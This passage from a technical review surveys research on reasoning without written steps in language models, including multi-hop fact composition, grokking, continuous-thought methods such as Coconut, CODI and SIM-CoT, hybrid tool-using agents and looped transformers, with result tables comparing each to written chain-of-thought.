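A model that has seen A with B and B with C can estimate both terms on the right, even if it has never seen A with C. Prystawski and colleagues proved that this route is more accurate for a chain of variables when the training data contain only neighbouring pairs. Their theorem assumes an ideal learner that matches its data but is also pulled towards treating all values as equally likely. For two variables that it has never seen together, its direct estimate is simply that all values are equally likely. When it goes through the variables in between, its estimate is on average

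λ × true probability + (1 − λ) × equal probability, with λ between 0 and 1

Suppose the true probability of a yes-or-no variable is 90% and λ is 0.6. The direct estimate is 50%, while the estimate through the intermediate variables is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%.

The researchers also trained transformers on artificial networks of 100 yes-or-no variables. Each training example showed only some of the variables, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. Writing out intermediate variables improved the models' estimates for those pairs only when the examples showed variables that were close together in the network. The intermediate variables the models chose were almost as useful as the best ones the researchers could have supplied. When training examples include both variables in a pair, a model can learn their relation directly and gains little from writing out intermediate variables.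 However, models that wrote out steps after training on local examples needed far less data than models trained on examples that showed every variable.

This account fits another of Balesni and colleagues' experiments. When they put Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace in the same training document, Llama 3 8B could answer some of the combined questions without written steps. They suggest that training on such documents makes Russ directly predictive of the city, Showing. If so, the model may have learnt to associate Russ directly with the city without ever retrieving his spouse. The same-document result is therefore weaker evidence of silent reasoning than the result with one real fact.

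### Very long training

A model can learn more than direct associations from combined examples. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 invented facts about each of 2,000 entities. The training data also contained many two-hop combinations of these facts, with only the final answer. The researchers kept 5% of the single facts out of all the combinations, so the model learnt those facts only individually.

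After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learnt its training data almost perfectly, but it had never got more than 9.2% of new combinations right. The researchers kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on new combinations rose to nearly 100%, except for combinations of the facts they had set aside. Accuracy on those was still zero after 2 million steps. A jump in accuracy on new examples long after a model has fitted its training data is known as grokking.

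Wang and colleagues examined the model's layers to explain both results. The model first memorised each combination separately. With more training, it learned to look up the linking entity in its lower layers and then use that entity to look up the answer in its upper layers. This method needs at most two copies of each single fact, one in the lower layers and one in the upper, whereas memorising requires storing every combination. Training eventually favours the method that stores less. The change came sooner when the data had more combinations per single fact, but increasing the number of entities at a fixed ratio made no difference. With 18 combinations per fact, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting its training data.

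The need for two copies also explains the failure. The upper layers acquire a copy of a fact only if some training example uses that fact for the second lookup. If no training example reaches osmium by way of another fact, a model may correctly answer that element 76 is osmium when asked directly but lack that fact in the upper layers, where the question about Euler requires it.

This may be why Balesni and colleagues' models did better with one real fact, since the real fact always came second and had probably been used in many ways in ordinary text. It cannot be the whole explanation, because their model still failed after they trained the second facts into higher layers. Questions that put the real fact first and the invented one second would help test the idea.

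### Training with the linking fact written out

In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of experiment but had their eight-layer model write the linking entity before the answer. It learnt faster than the model trained without written steps. It also succeeded almost perfectly on combinations of the facts that the researchers had set aside, where the other model had failed completely.

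The researchers describe what the model learnt as a two-stage internal circuit, with one stage for each written step. On familiar kinds of combination, they could read the linking entity at layer 3, rather than at layer 5 as in a model trained only on answers. In principle, this leaves five layers instead of three for the remaining lookup.

But the model doesn't need those spare layers, because it writes the linking entity and starts the next lookup from the first layer. It can then use the same copy of a fact whether the fact comes first or second, which probably explains why it succeeds with the facts that had been a problem before. The experiment is good evidence that training on written steps teaches a model to combine facts, but not that the model can then combine them without writing the steps. If a developer removed the linking entity from the output, the second lookup would have to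 happen in the upper layers again, and the earlier link at layer 3 would help only if those layers had a copy of the fact.

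## Replacing written steps with hidden vectors

After a model writes down an intermediate fact, it can start looking up the next one in its first layer. A continuous thought, a hidden state fed back as the next input, lets the model do the same without writing any words. Unlike a filler dot, each continuous thought therefore adds a full forward pass to the model's serial depth.

### How Coconut works

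*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version, Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought). A language model normally takes as its next input the embedding of the token it just wrote, which is the vector that represents that token. In Coconut, a marker after the question switches the model to a latent mode, in which it writes no tokens and the hidden state at each position becomes the input embedding at the next one. A second marker switches the model back to text for the answer. Hao and colleagues also tried using a small classifier to end the latent mode, but a fixed number of vectors worked about as well.

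Nobody knows what numbers a good vector should contain, so the training data cannot include correct ones. Hao and colleagues instead adapted stepwise internalisation, putting vectors where the removed text had been. In one of their problems, John's grass grows half an inch a month, he cuts it from 4 inches to 2, and each cut costs $100. The question is what he pays per year. With two vectors for each written step, training goes through these stages:

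| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 − 2 = 2, 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4, 12 ÷ 4 = 3, 100 × 3 = 300, then the answer |
| 1 | 2 vectors, 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4, 12 ÷ 4 = 3, 100 × 3 = 300, then the answer |
| 2 | 4 vectors, 12 ÷ 4 = 3, 100 × 3 = 300, then the answer |
| 3 | 6 vectors, 100 × 3 = 300, then the answer |
| 4 | 6 vectors, then the answer |

The loss covers only the text that remains, so in stage 1 training changes the vectors in whatever way makes the later equations and the answer more probable. The vectors need not summarise the missing equation. The method also slows training. A model can process a written solution in one pass because all its tokens are known in advance, but it has to compute six vectors one after another.

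### What Coconut gained

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on GSM8K-style word problems and on two logic tasks with invented words. A ProntoQA problem gives rules such as "each yumpus is a lorpus" and asks whether a statement is true. ProsQA asks which of two categories someone belongs to, and has more misleading branches. To find out what the vectors contribute, the researchers also ran the same curriculum with pause tokens instead of vectors, and with neither.

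| Task | No steps | Curriculum, nothing added | Curriculum, pause tokens | Coconut | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 16.5% | 21.6% | 24.1% | 34.1% | 42.9% |
| ProntoQA | 93.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| ProsQA | 76.7% | 95.5% | 96.6% | 97.0% | 77.5% |

On GSM8K, Coconut closed 67% of the accuracy gap between answering directly and writing out steps, and took 0.09 seconds per problem, compared with 0.26 for written steps. It was more accurate than written steps on both logic tasks. The share of the gap closed is not a useful measure on ProsQA, one of the logic tasks, because written steps added less than a percentage point there.

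The vectors contributed almost nothing to the logic results, since the curriculum alone did nearly as well. On GSM8K, the curriculum accounts for 5.1 of the 17.6 points gained over direct answers, the extra positions for 2.5, and feeding the hidden states back for the other 10. But those 10 points may overstate the value of the vectors, because stepwise internalisation, which removes the written steps more gradually, had already reached 30% with GPT-2 and no vectors.

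The benefit also shrank in larger models. With one vector per step, Coconut raised GSM8K accuracy from 26.0% to 31.7% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but only from 42.2% to 43.6% in one with 8 billion. Hao and colleagues suggest that long training on text makes it harder for a model to switch to reasoning with vectors.

### Several paths in one vector

Coconut's success on ProsQA led to the idea that one vector can hold several search paths at once. One ProsQA problem asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The rules connect these categories to Tom:

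| Links from Tom | Categories reached |
|---|---|
| 1 | terpus, dumpus |
| 2 | fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus |
| 3 | lempus, yerpus |

A model that writes its steps has to choose one category at a time. If it goes from terpus to fompus, it reaches yerpus and a dead end. Hao and colleagues found that models in this position often invented a rule to continue. A vector could represent every category in a row of the table at once.

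They tested for this by making Coconut return to text after one or two vectors and checking which category it was most likely to write. In one problem, the most likely category after one vector was "lempus", with a probability of 33%. After two, it was "rorpus", on a different branch, with a probability of 87%, so the model had evidently kept that branch open.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer transformer can search this way. In their design, the vector after c steps is

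(sum of the embeddings of everything reached within c links) ÷ √(number of things reached)

Each embedding has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. After three steps, the vector for Tom's problem combines nine embeddings: Tom's and those of the eight categories. Its overlap is 1/√9, or one third, with the embedding of "lempus" and zero with that of "scrompus", so the model can identify the answer.

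The first layer gathers the two ends of each rule at one position. In the second layer, the current vector attends to every rule whose starting category it contains and adds the category that the rule leads to. A further calculation removes noise and makes the weights equal again. Each vector extends all paths by one link, so the method needs D vectors, where D is the longest distance between any two connected points in the graph. The best known method with written steps needs a number of steps that grows with n², where n is the number of points.

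The proof does not show that vectors are better than text, because nobody has shown that written reasoning needs more than D steps. It also uses vectors with about as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary, so it doesn't show how many paths a vector of ordinary size can hold.

Zhu and colleagues then trained two-layer models on ProsQA problems that need three or four links. Coconut was almost always right, while models with and without written steps both scored about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. A 12-layer model with written steps reached 83%. Coconut's vectors overlapped most with categories at the edge of the search, including ones off the correct path, although the training examples showed only the correct path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation for a simplified version of the task. The strength with which the model follows the links it finds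 stays limited during training, so it keeps several options.

The comparison with text is somewhat unfair because the written examples show only the finished path. They leave out dead ends and backtracking, so the model gets no written examples of how to recover from a wrong turn.

There is also good evidence that GPT-2 does not need its vectors for this task. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained a Coconut model that scored 98.0% on ProsQA, and 97.8% when they removed all its vectors at test time. They found the same search-like pattern in a model trained with the same curriculum but with learned tokens instead of fed-back vectors. ProsQA paths have at most six steps, which GPT-2 can probably fit into its 12 layers. Zhu and colleagues' models have only two layers and may depend on the vectors, so the two findings are compatible. But a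 search-like pattern does not by itself show that the vectors carry out a search.

### CODI and the hidden state before the answer

Coconut's curriculum gives the vectors only indirect guidance, and the model may forget what it learnt in one stage when it moves to the next. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the stages with a single round of training in which one model learns two tasks. As the teacher, it reads the question and the correct written steps and learns to produce the steps and the answer. As the student, it produces six vectors and then the answer.

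Both versions end with "The answer is:". At the colon, the teacher's hidden states contain what it has gathered from the written steps, so Shen and colleagues trained the student to match them there:

loss = α × teacher's loss + β × student's loss + γ × average difference between their hidden states at the colon

The average covers every layer, and only the student's states move towards the teacher's. The vectors have no training target of their own, but they have to contain whatever lets the student reach the state it would have reached by reading the steps.

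GPT-2 scored 43.7% on GSM8K with the full method and 24.5% without the matching term. The full method also leaves the final calculation out of the teacher's text, because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it and its hidden state would contain little else worth matching. With the calculation left in, GPT-2 scored 31.7%.

| Model and training text | No steps | CODI | Written steps | Share of gap closed |
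|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, equations only | 19.1% | 43.7% | 44.1% | 98% |
| GPT-2, full sentences | 19.1% | 35.3% | 34.8% | 103% |
| Llama 1B, equations only | 30.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% | 80% |
| Llama 1B, full sentences | 30.9% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 81% |

With CODI, GPT-2 was almost as accurate as with written steps, which Coconut had not achieved, and it answered 2.7 times as fast as a model that wrote equations. Accuracy peaked at six hidden vectors and fell when more were added, even though longer written solutions usually help with harder problems.

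### SIM-CoT and the collapse of training

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) investigated in *SIM-CoT* why adding vectors can reduce accuracy. As they increased the number of hidden steps in Coconut, accuracy rose at first, but with five steps it fell as low as 12.5%. In the failed model, the vectors had become almost identical and had moved away from the region of the word embeddings. When the researchers converted the vectors to tokens, they found mostly numbers. The plus and minus signs had disappeared, so the model no longer had a record of which operations to perform.

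Their remedy gives each vector its own target. During training, a second language model receives only the k-th vector and has to write the k-th step of the solution. If the vector lacks the operation or a number from that step, the second model cannot write the equation, and training uses its error to adjust the main model. The developers discard the second model after training, so answering takes no longer than before.

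Wei and colleagues added this supervision to both Coconut and CODI. The GSM8K accuracies in the table come from their own runs and differ slightly from the earlier ones.

| Model | No steps | Coconut → with SIM-CoT | CODI → with SIM-CoT | Written steps | Best share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.1% | 36.6% → 44.8% | 42.0% → 42.6% | 42.7% | 109% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8% | 33.2% → 42.2% | 52.7% → 56.1% | 58.4% | 92% |
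| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3% | not reported | 60.8% → 62.3% | 71.5% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | not reported | 61.1% → 64.1% | 71.7% | 76% |

Supervising each step helped Coconut most and kept it stable with 8 or 16 hidden vectors. With this supervision, Coconut outperformed written steps in GPT-2, but about a quarter of the gap between them remained in the two larger models. The 8-billion-parameter model did better with vectors than with written steps on two easier sets of word problems, SVAMP (79.4% versus 73.1%) and MultiArith (100.0% versus 98.3%), so it seems to fall behind on harder problems.

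The written steps in these experiments are short strings of equations, averaging about 27 tokens. Newer models write much fuller solutions, and Qwen3 8B gets about 90% of GSM8K problems right even with its reasoning mode off. That score is not directly comparable to those in the table, but the gap between vectors and the best written reasoning is probably wider than they show.

### Whether the vectors do the calculation

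A model that uses hidden vectors can outperform one that answers directly even if the vectors calculate nothing. The training may have improved the ordinary layers, as it did on ProsQA. The model may also have learned a shortcut that works on typical problems without following the steps. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by reading, removing and swapping the vectors.

Attempts to read these vectors have been encouraging. Shen and colleagues converted CODI's vectors into their most likely tokens and looked for the intermediate results of the written solution. In problems that CODI got right, these results were among the top five tokens 97.1% of the time when the solution had one intermediate result, and 75.0% when it had three. In one problem, the vectors gave 20, 7 and 27, which led to the answer 9, but the vectors between them had no obvious meaning.

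However, Aswal and colleagues found even more readable results in the vectors of a GPT-2 model trained with pause tokens, which scored only 26.4% on GSM8K. The order of the readable results also matched the written steps less closely as the solution progressed. A number can therefore be present in a hidden state without the model using it to answer.

Removing the vectors is a more direct test. Aswal and colleagues did this to their finished GPT-2 models on GSM8K:

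| Training method | With vectors or pauses | Removed at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum with pause tokens | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with stages mixed | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut and CODI clearly use their vectors on word problems. The size of the drop in accuracy when the vectors are removed is less informative, because a model trained with vectors is unprepared to answer without them. Without its vectors, Coconut scored well below the 16.5% of a model trained to answer directly, so its 28-point drop overstates how much the vectors helped. CODI scored 25.6% without its vectors, above the 19.1% that Shen and colleagues reported for direct answers, so some of its gain seems to come from better-trained layers rather than the vectors.

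The model trained on a mix of curriculum stages performed better without its hidden vectors. The mix probably included stages with full written steps, so the model may have gone back to writing out its reasoning when the vectors were removed. A test that removes the vectors should therefore also check what the model writes instead.

Aswal and colleagues also ran each model on one problem while inserting hidden states from another. On GSM8K, inserting them at all the vector positions moved the output of Coconut and CODI strongly towards the other problem's answer, but on ProsQA it had no effect. When they greatly amplified the parts of the vectors to which the answer was most sensitive, some of Coconut's ProsQA answers changed, so the vectors could influence its answers there even though it didn't normally need them.

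Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, concluding that the vectors are compressed but faithful versions of the written steps. They base this on being able to predict the steps' hidden states from the vectors with a simple linear formula. Their interventions are hard to reconcile with this conclusion. Removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. Replacing a problem's vectors with another problem's changed 2.5%, whereas replacing its written steps changed 95.0%.

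Chang and colleagues changed up to 24.1% of answers by shifting a vector in a direction that favoured the correct answer. This shows that an experimenter can steer the model through its vectors, but not that the model normally relies on them. They studied models with up to 8 billion parameters. Larger models may need the vectors less than GPT-2 does, which would fit Coconut's very small gain on the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

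### A chain that gets too long

Word problems are a poor test of whether the vectors work step by step, because they can be solved in many ways. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) used CODI to train a three-layer model on a task whose steps have a fixed order. The model receives a list of numbers, multiplies the running result by the next number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 50. For 7, 9, 4, the first step gives 7 × 9 + 1 = 64, which leaves 14, and the second gives 14 × 4 + 1 = 57, which leaves 7.

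With lists of this length, the middle value (14 in the example) could be read from all six vectors. To find where this value affected the answer, Liang and Pan changed the second number and then restored the original hidden states at one position at a time. Restoring them at the marker before the first vector recovered every correct answer. Restoring them at the first vector recovered about 80%, at the second about 70% in the earlier layers, and at the later ones none. The ordinary layers had thus largely computed the middle value before the vectors began, and the last number in the list reached the answer by a separate route.

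With three multiplications, both intermediate values were readable, but with four or more, only the last one or two were. The model did not use its six vectors to hold six results in turn, although this was possible in principle, and giving it up to 20 vectors did not reliably help.

This shortcut often worked because multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible results (0, 10, 20, 30 and 40), so most of what came before no longer matters. A model can then do fairly well from a rough summary and the last few numbers. When Liang and Pan instead used a prime such as 41, every earlier number continued to matter. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the last intermediate value was no longer readable either.

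They got the same pattern with a task that has no arithmetic, where they could choose directly how much information each step discards. This is strong evidence that a small CODI model takes shortcuts on long chains when the task allows them and fails otherwise. Larger models might do better, but high accuracy on a long problem is not enough to show that the model used its vectors to work through it one step at a time.

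### Vectors in an agent that uses tools

Nearly all of these experiments used small models and school-level or artificial problems. Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, applied the idea to Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters that can run Python code and search the web. Tools need commands in text, so the model alternates between modes. It writes a marker to begin a stretch of vectors, and the stretch ends when a vector comes closer to the embedding of the closing marker than to that of any other token. Before a hidden state h becomes the next input, a small network adjusts it:

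next input = h + W₂ σ(W₁h)

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function. The adjustment brings the hidden state closer to the word embeddings that the first layer normally receives. Without it, the 14-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 fell from 88.2% to 71.4%.

Zou and colleagues started with 54,000 written solutions and marked some of the steps for conversion to vectors. The target for each vector was the embedding of the word at that position. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for right answers, correct format and the use of both tools. The model shifted more of its reasoning into vectors during this stage, although the reward included no term for this.

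The table compares the 14-billion-parameter agent with Coconut and text-only versions of the same model.

| Test | Coconut | Text, fine-tuned | Hybrid, fine-tuned | Text, best after reinforcement learning | Hybrid, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 61.2% | 83.8% | 84.2% | 87.4% | 88.2% |
| AIME 2026 | 15.2% | 31.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 29.3% | 43.9% | 45.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% |
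| MuSiQue | 17.5% | 28.0% | 29.5% | 32.0% | 34.5% |

The hybrid agent scored far higher than Coconut and at least as high as the text-only agents. Its lead over the text-only agents was within the margin of error in mathematics, which averages 3.8 points, but was larger on tasks that require web searches. On WebWalker, for example, it scored 49.5%, compared with 40.5% for the best text-only agent of its size. Some of that advantage may come from the reward for using both tools rather than from the vectors. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, the 8-billion-parameter hybrid scored 43.7% with that reward and 38.8% without it, the same as the best text-only agent.

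The researchers also interfered with the vectors while the 14-billion-parameter agent solved MATH-500 problems:

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.2% |
| Each vector replaced by the nearest word's embedding | 87.2% |
| Vectors shuffled within each stretch | 76.4% |
| Each stretch cut to one vector | 75.0% |
| Vectors taken from another problem | 48.6% |
| Vectors replaced by random words' embeddings | 44.6% |

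The agent relies heavily on its vectors, and their content and order both matter. But replacing them with ordinary words lowers its score by only one point. This agent therefore gains little from a vector's ability to hold more than a word, including any ability to hold several paths at once. Its vectors work much like hidden text, as one would expect from how Zou and colleagues trained them.

This also limits the savings on mathematics. The hybrid agent used 284 text tokens and 183 vectors per problem, for a total of 467 passes, while the text-only agent used 497 tokens. Zou and colleagues report larger savings across all the tests combined, with answers 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast.

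The close match with words helps oversight. Converting each vector to its nearest word gives a readable text, and the agent performs almost as well on those words alone, so the text contains nearly everything the agent uses. Researchers can also read numbers in the vectors of Coconut and CODI, but the answer may not depend on those numbers.

### Written rationales in the training data

All four methods still learn from written steps. Coconut's training begins with full written solutions, CODI gives them to its teacher model, and SIM-CoT needs a separate piece of text for each hidden step. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut's vectors on questions and answers alone, GPT-2 scored 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly below the 16.5% of a model with no vectors.

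In Liang and Pan's experiments, CODI's intermediate values remained readable when the researchers stopped matching hidden states but kept training on written steps. The values disappeared when the researchers dropped both. Zou and colleagues' reinforcement learning needs only a way to check answers, but it starts from a model that has already been trained on 54,000 written solutions.

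## Running the same layers repeatedly before each word

A looped transformer, a design also called recurrent depth, runs some of its layers several times before it produces each token. It can learn to do this from ordinary text, and it needs no extra positions in the input. A continuous thought also gives a model another full pass through its layers, but it takes up a new position, and the methods for training these vectors use written rationales.

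### How the loop works

A model that runs a block of k layers r times performs kr layers of computation in sequence, with the parameters of only k layers. For example, running four layers six times gives a serial depth of 24 layers.

Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, define how loops differ from continuous thoughts. A continuous thought passes a hidden state to the next position, while a looped transformer feeds the block's output at every position back into the block at the same position. One loop over "23 × 47" therefore updates the hidden states of all its tokens together, without lengthening the sequence. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that loops take up no room in the model's input, while written steps and continuous thoughts take up more as the reasoning gets longer.

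Looping still takes time and memory. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), the delay before each token grows in proportion to the number of loops. Standard software also stores separate attention data for every layer in every loop.

### Many layers with few parameters

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, tested whether reasoning problems need many parameters or only many layers. They compared each looped model with an ordinary model that had the same number of parameters but ran its layers once, and with another that did the same amount of computation but had separate parameters for every layer.

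The first task was to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers. The second was to jump back repeatedly through a string of 256 letters, using the letter at each stop to find the next place. The third used artificial word problems written as equations. For addition, the models trained on questions and answers without written steps.

| Task | One layer, run once | One layer, looped | Separate layers, same computation |
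|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 loops) | 100.0% (12 layers) |
| Following 32 jumps | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 loops) | 99.6% (6 layers) |
| Artificial word problems | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 loops) | 73.2% (8 layers) |

On these tasks, one layer's parameters were enough if the model could use them repeatedly. The first two tasks suit a loop especially well because they consist of the same operation repeated many times.

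Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of general text. The largest had 24 layers and 1 billion parameters. The table gives average percentage accuracy on four groups of tests. An example problem from the last group is to find d when a = 1, b = 2, c = a and d = b.

| Model | Recalling facts | Questions about a given text | Word problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
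| 4 layers | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, 6 loops | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 12 layers | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, 2 loops | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 24 layers | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |

Both looped models beat the 24-layer model on simple reasoning, and the 12-layer one also beat it on word problems. Both did worse at recalling facts, probably because they had fewer parameters to store them. In principle, a loop could help with questions that combine two facts, since the model could look up the second fact in the same layers as the first. These recall tests mostly measure memorised knowledge, so they give little evidence of whether looping helps with such questions.

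More loops brought diminishing returns. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the total number of layers, so each doubling of depth added about the same number of points.

Looping may help partly because it forces the model to learn operations it can reuse. Saunshi and colleagues trained an ordinary 24-layer model, without loops, using a penalty that made successive blocks of layers similar to one another. Its score on word problems rose from 29.3% to 36.4%, and its recall of facts did not get worse.

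### Varying the number of loops

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a larger looped model, with 3.5 billion parameters, and trained it on 800 billion tokens. Two layers turn the input into vectors e, a block R of four layers loops, and two final layers produce the next token. The loop starts from random numbers s₀ and repeats

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

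The block receives e on every loop, so the input stays available however many loops run. With r loops, the model has 2 + 4r + 2 layers of serial depth, or 132 layers for 32 loops.

The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training, with an average of about 32, so that users could later choose how many to run. To save memory, they traced errors back through only the last eight loops. Their first two attempts failed. In one, the hidden states became the same for every token. In the other, the model learnt to ignore the result of the previous loop and did equally well with 1 loop or 32. A model built with a loop therefore does not necessarily learn to use it.

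They also trained a second model with the same design and on the same text, but ran its middle block only once. The GSM8K scores are for prompts with eight worked examples. ARC Challenge and SciQ are tests of school science.

| Model | Training tokens | GSM8K | ARC Challenge | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary twin | 180 billion | 1.8% | 27.0% | 73.2% |
| Looped model, 32 loops | 180 billion | 9.0% | 29.2% | 80.6% |
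| Looped model, 1 loop | 800 billion | 0.0% | 24.1% | 47.1% |
| Looped model, 32 loops | 800 billion | 34.8% | 38.2% | 93.5% |

The twin has the same number of parameters as the looped model but does far less computation. Training the looped model took almost as much computation as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters would need. The comparison therefore shows that loops improve a model of a given size, but not that they use computation better than more layers would. A July 2024 version of OLMo, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the same GSM8K test. Its successor, which is the same size and was trained on five times as much text as the looped model, scored 61.9%.

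The GSM8K result is also weak evidence that loops can replace written steps, because the model used both. With one loop, it got nothing right even though the prompt showed it how to write out its working. With 32 loops, it could make use of that working, and it scored 34.8%, or 42.1% under a more lenient way of finding the answer in its output. Without worked examples in the prompt, it scored 24.9% and 38.1% on the same two measures. These lower scores do not give the accuracy of direct answers, because a model can still write steps without being shown examples.

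The model benefited from more loops when it had more text to take into account. On ARC Challenge, accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt had no solved examples, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. Geiping and colleagues also let the model stop looping once another loop hardly changed its prediction. Questions about moral scenarios then took an average of 3.5 more loops than high-school mathematics questions, so the number of loops is not a simple measure of how much calculation a question needs. The model's score on a conversation test barely changed when it stopped early, or when it kept the attention data for only four loops at a time, which uses much less memory.

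*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes the Ouro models, which use the same design and have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. They were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Geiping and colleagues used. Training began with eight loops and later used four. Xu and Sato cite Ouro as one of several looped models with competitive results. The developers also fine-tuned both sizes on reasoning to make "Thinking" versions, so they used loops alongside such training rather than in place of it.

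### Loops trained on written steps

Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, aimed to replace written reasoning steps. Earlier methods that used hidden vectors instead had matched written steps in GPT-2 but fell behind in larger models. Fan and colleagues attributed this to the models producing their vectors one after another, which is slow, and to most of the methods giving only indirect guidance about what the vectors should contain.

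Their method, LOTUS, places blank positions after the question, in blocks that correspond to the steps of a written solution. The whole model then runs over all the blocks together several times:

h₀ = f(E), then hₜ = f(E + hₜ₋₁)

E stands for the learnt vectors at the blank positions, f for the model, which can also attend to the question, and hₜ for the hidden states after loop t. After the last loop, training compares each position with the token that a written solution would have there:

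loss = answer loss + λ × step loss

For 23 × 47, the three blocks might correspond to 23 × 7 = 161, 23 × 40 = 920 and 161 + 920 = 1081. The model can work on the first two at the same time. The third depends on their results, which later loops can pass to it. After training, the model produces its answer from the blocks' hidden states without ever turning the blocks into words.

With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, LOTUS came within one percentage point of the accuracy of written steps on GSM8K, and its average on other sets of mathematics problems was higher. Its reasoning phase was 2.5 times as fast as writing out equations and 6.9 times as fast as writing full sentences. In the SIM-CoT experiments on a Llama model of the same size, written steps added 33 points to the accuracy of direct answers. If the gap was similar in the LOTUS experiments, LOTUS closed about 97% of it, compared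 with 72% for SIM-CoT.

This is the strongest result so far for replacing written steps in a model of that size, but its range is narrow because grade-school problems need only a few short steps and the number of blocks is fixed in advance. LOTUS also needs a written solution for every training problem. Fan and colleagues found that the method performed worse without either the loops or the training on the solution's tokens.

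They could read most of the correct intermediate steps from the finished hidden states, and sometimes valid alternatives that were not in the training solutions. Finding the correct steps is less surprising than finding the alternatives, because training rewards the model for making exactly those tokens readable. The experiments with Coconut and CODI showed that a model does not necessarily use a readable number for its answer.

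### Loops compared with written steps in theory

Xu and Sato compared how many loops and how many written steps a problem requires. They describe a problem as a network of small calculations in which some results feed into others. The network's size is the number of calculations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain in which each calculation depends on the one before.

Adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions, so the network of additions has size seven. But four of the additions can happen at once, then two, then one, so its depth is three. A model that writes its steps does one calculation at a time, so it needs a number of steps proportional to the size. Xu and Sato proved that a looped model can do each round in parallel, so it needs a number of loops proportional to the depth. The same holds for continuous thoughts. However, the proof requires a larger model, with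 enough room to hold all the results of a round at once.

The difference matters most when there are few repetitions. If standard conjectures about complexity classes are right, a model with about log n loops can solve problems that a model with about log n written steps cannot. One such problem is tracking objects through a list of n rearrangements. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a single layer looped about log n times can do this, which matches the number of rounds needed to combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs until one remains. They also proved that T loops can imitate T written steps, provided the model always writes its most probable token.

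Xu and Sato trained small models on four tasks to test the theory:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 rearrangements | 0.8% | 100.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Finding whether two points in a network connect | 95.8% | 99.0% | 81.0% | 100.0% |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4% | 99.7% | 47.3% | 82.5% |
| Counting the edits between two strings | 72.9% | 90.7% | 76.5% | 94.8% |

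The looped models needed far fewer repetitions, although 64 written steps gave slightly better results on two of the tasks. A loop takes more computation than a written step because it recomputes the hidden states at every position, while a step adds only one token. Xu and Sato argue that the two take similar time, since a loop's calculations can run in parallel on modern chips.

Written steps have an advantage when a problem calls for random choices. Some counting problems, such as estimating how many ways a set of conditions can be satisfied, can be approximated well using random samples. A model that writes steps can make a random choice at every token and use it in later steps, while a looped model, as Xu and Sato define it, makes no random choices until it picks an output token. They proved that written steps can solve some problems that loops cannot, if randomness helps with such counting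 problems, as many researchers expect. Geiping and colleagues' model starts from random numbers, but they designed it to reach the same result whatever those numbers are.

Looping also loses its advantage on problems that cannot be split into parts and solved in parallel. A model would have to run all its layers 500 times before writing its first word to match the serial depth of a 500-token written answer, whereas the finished Ouro models run theirs four times.

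### Opaque serial depth

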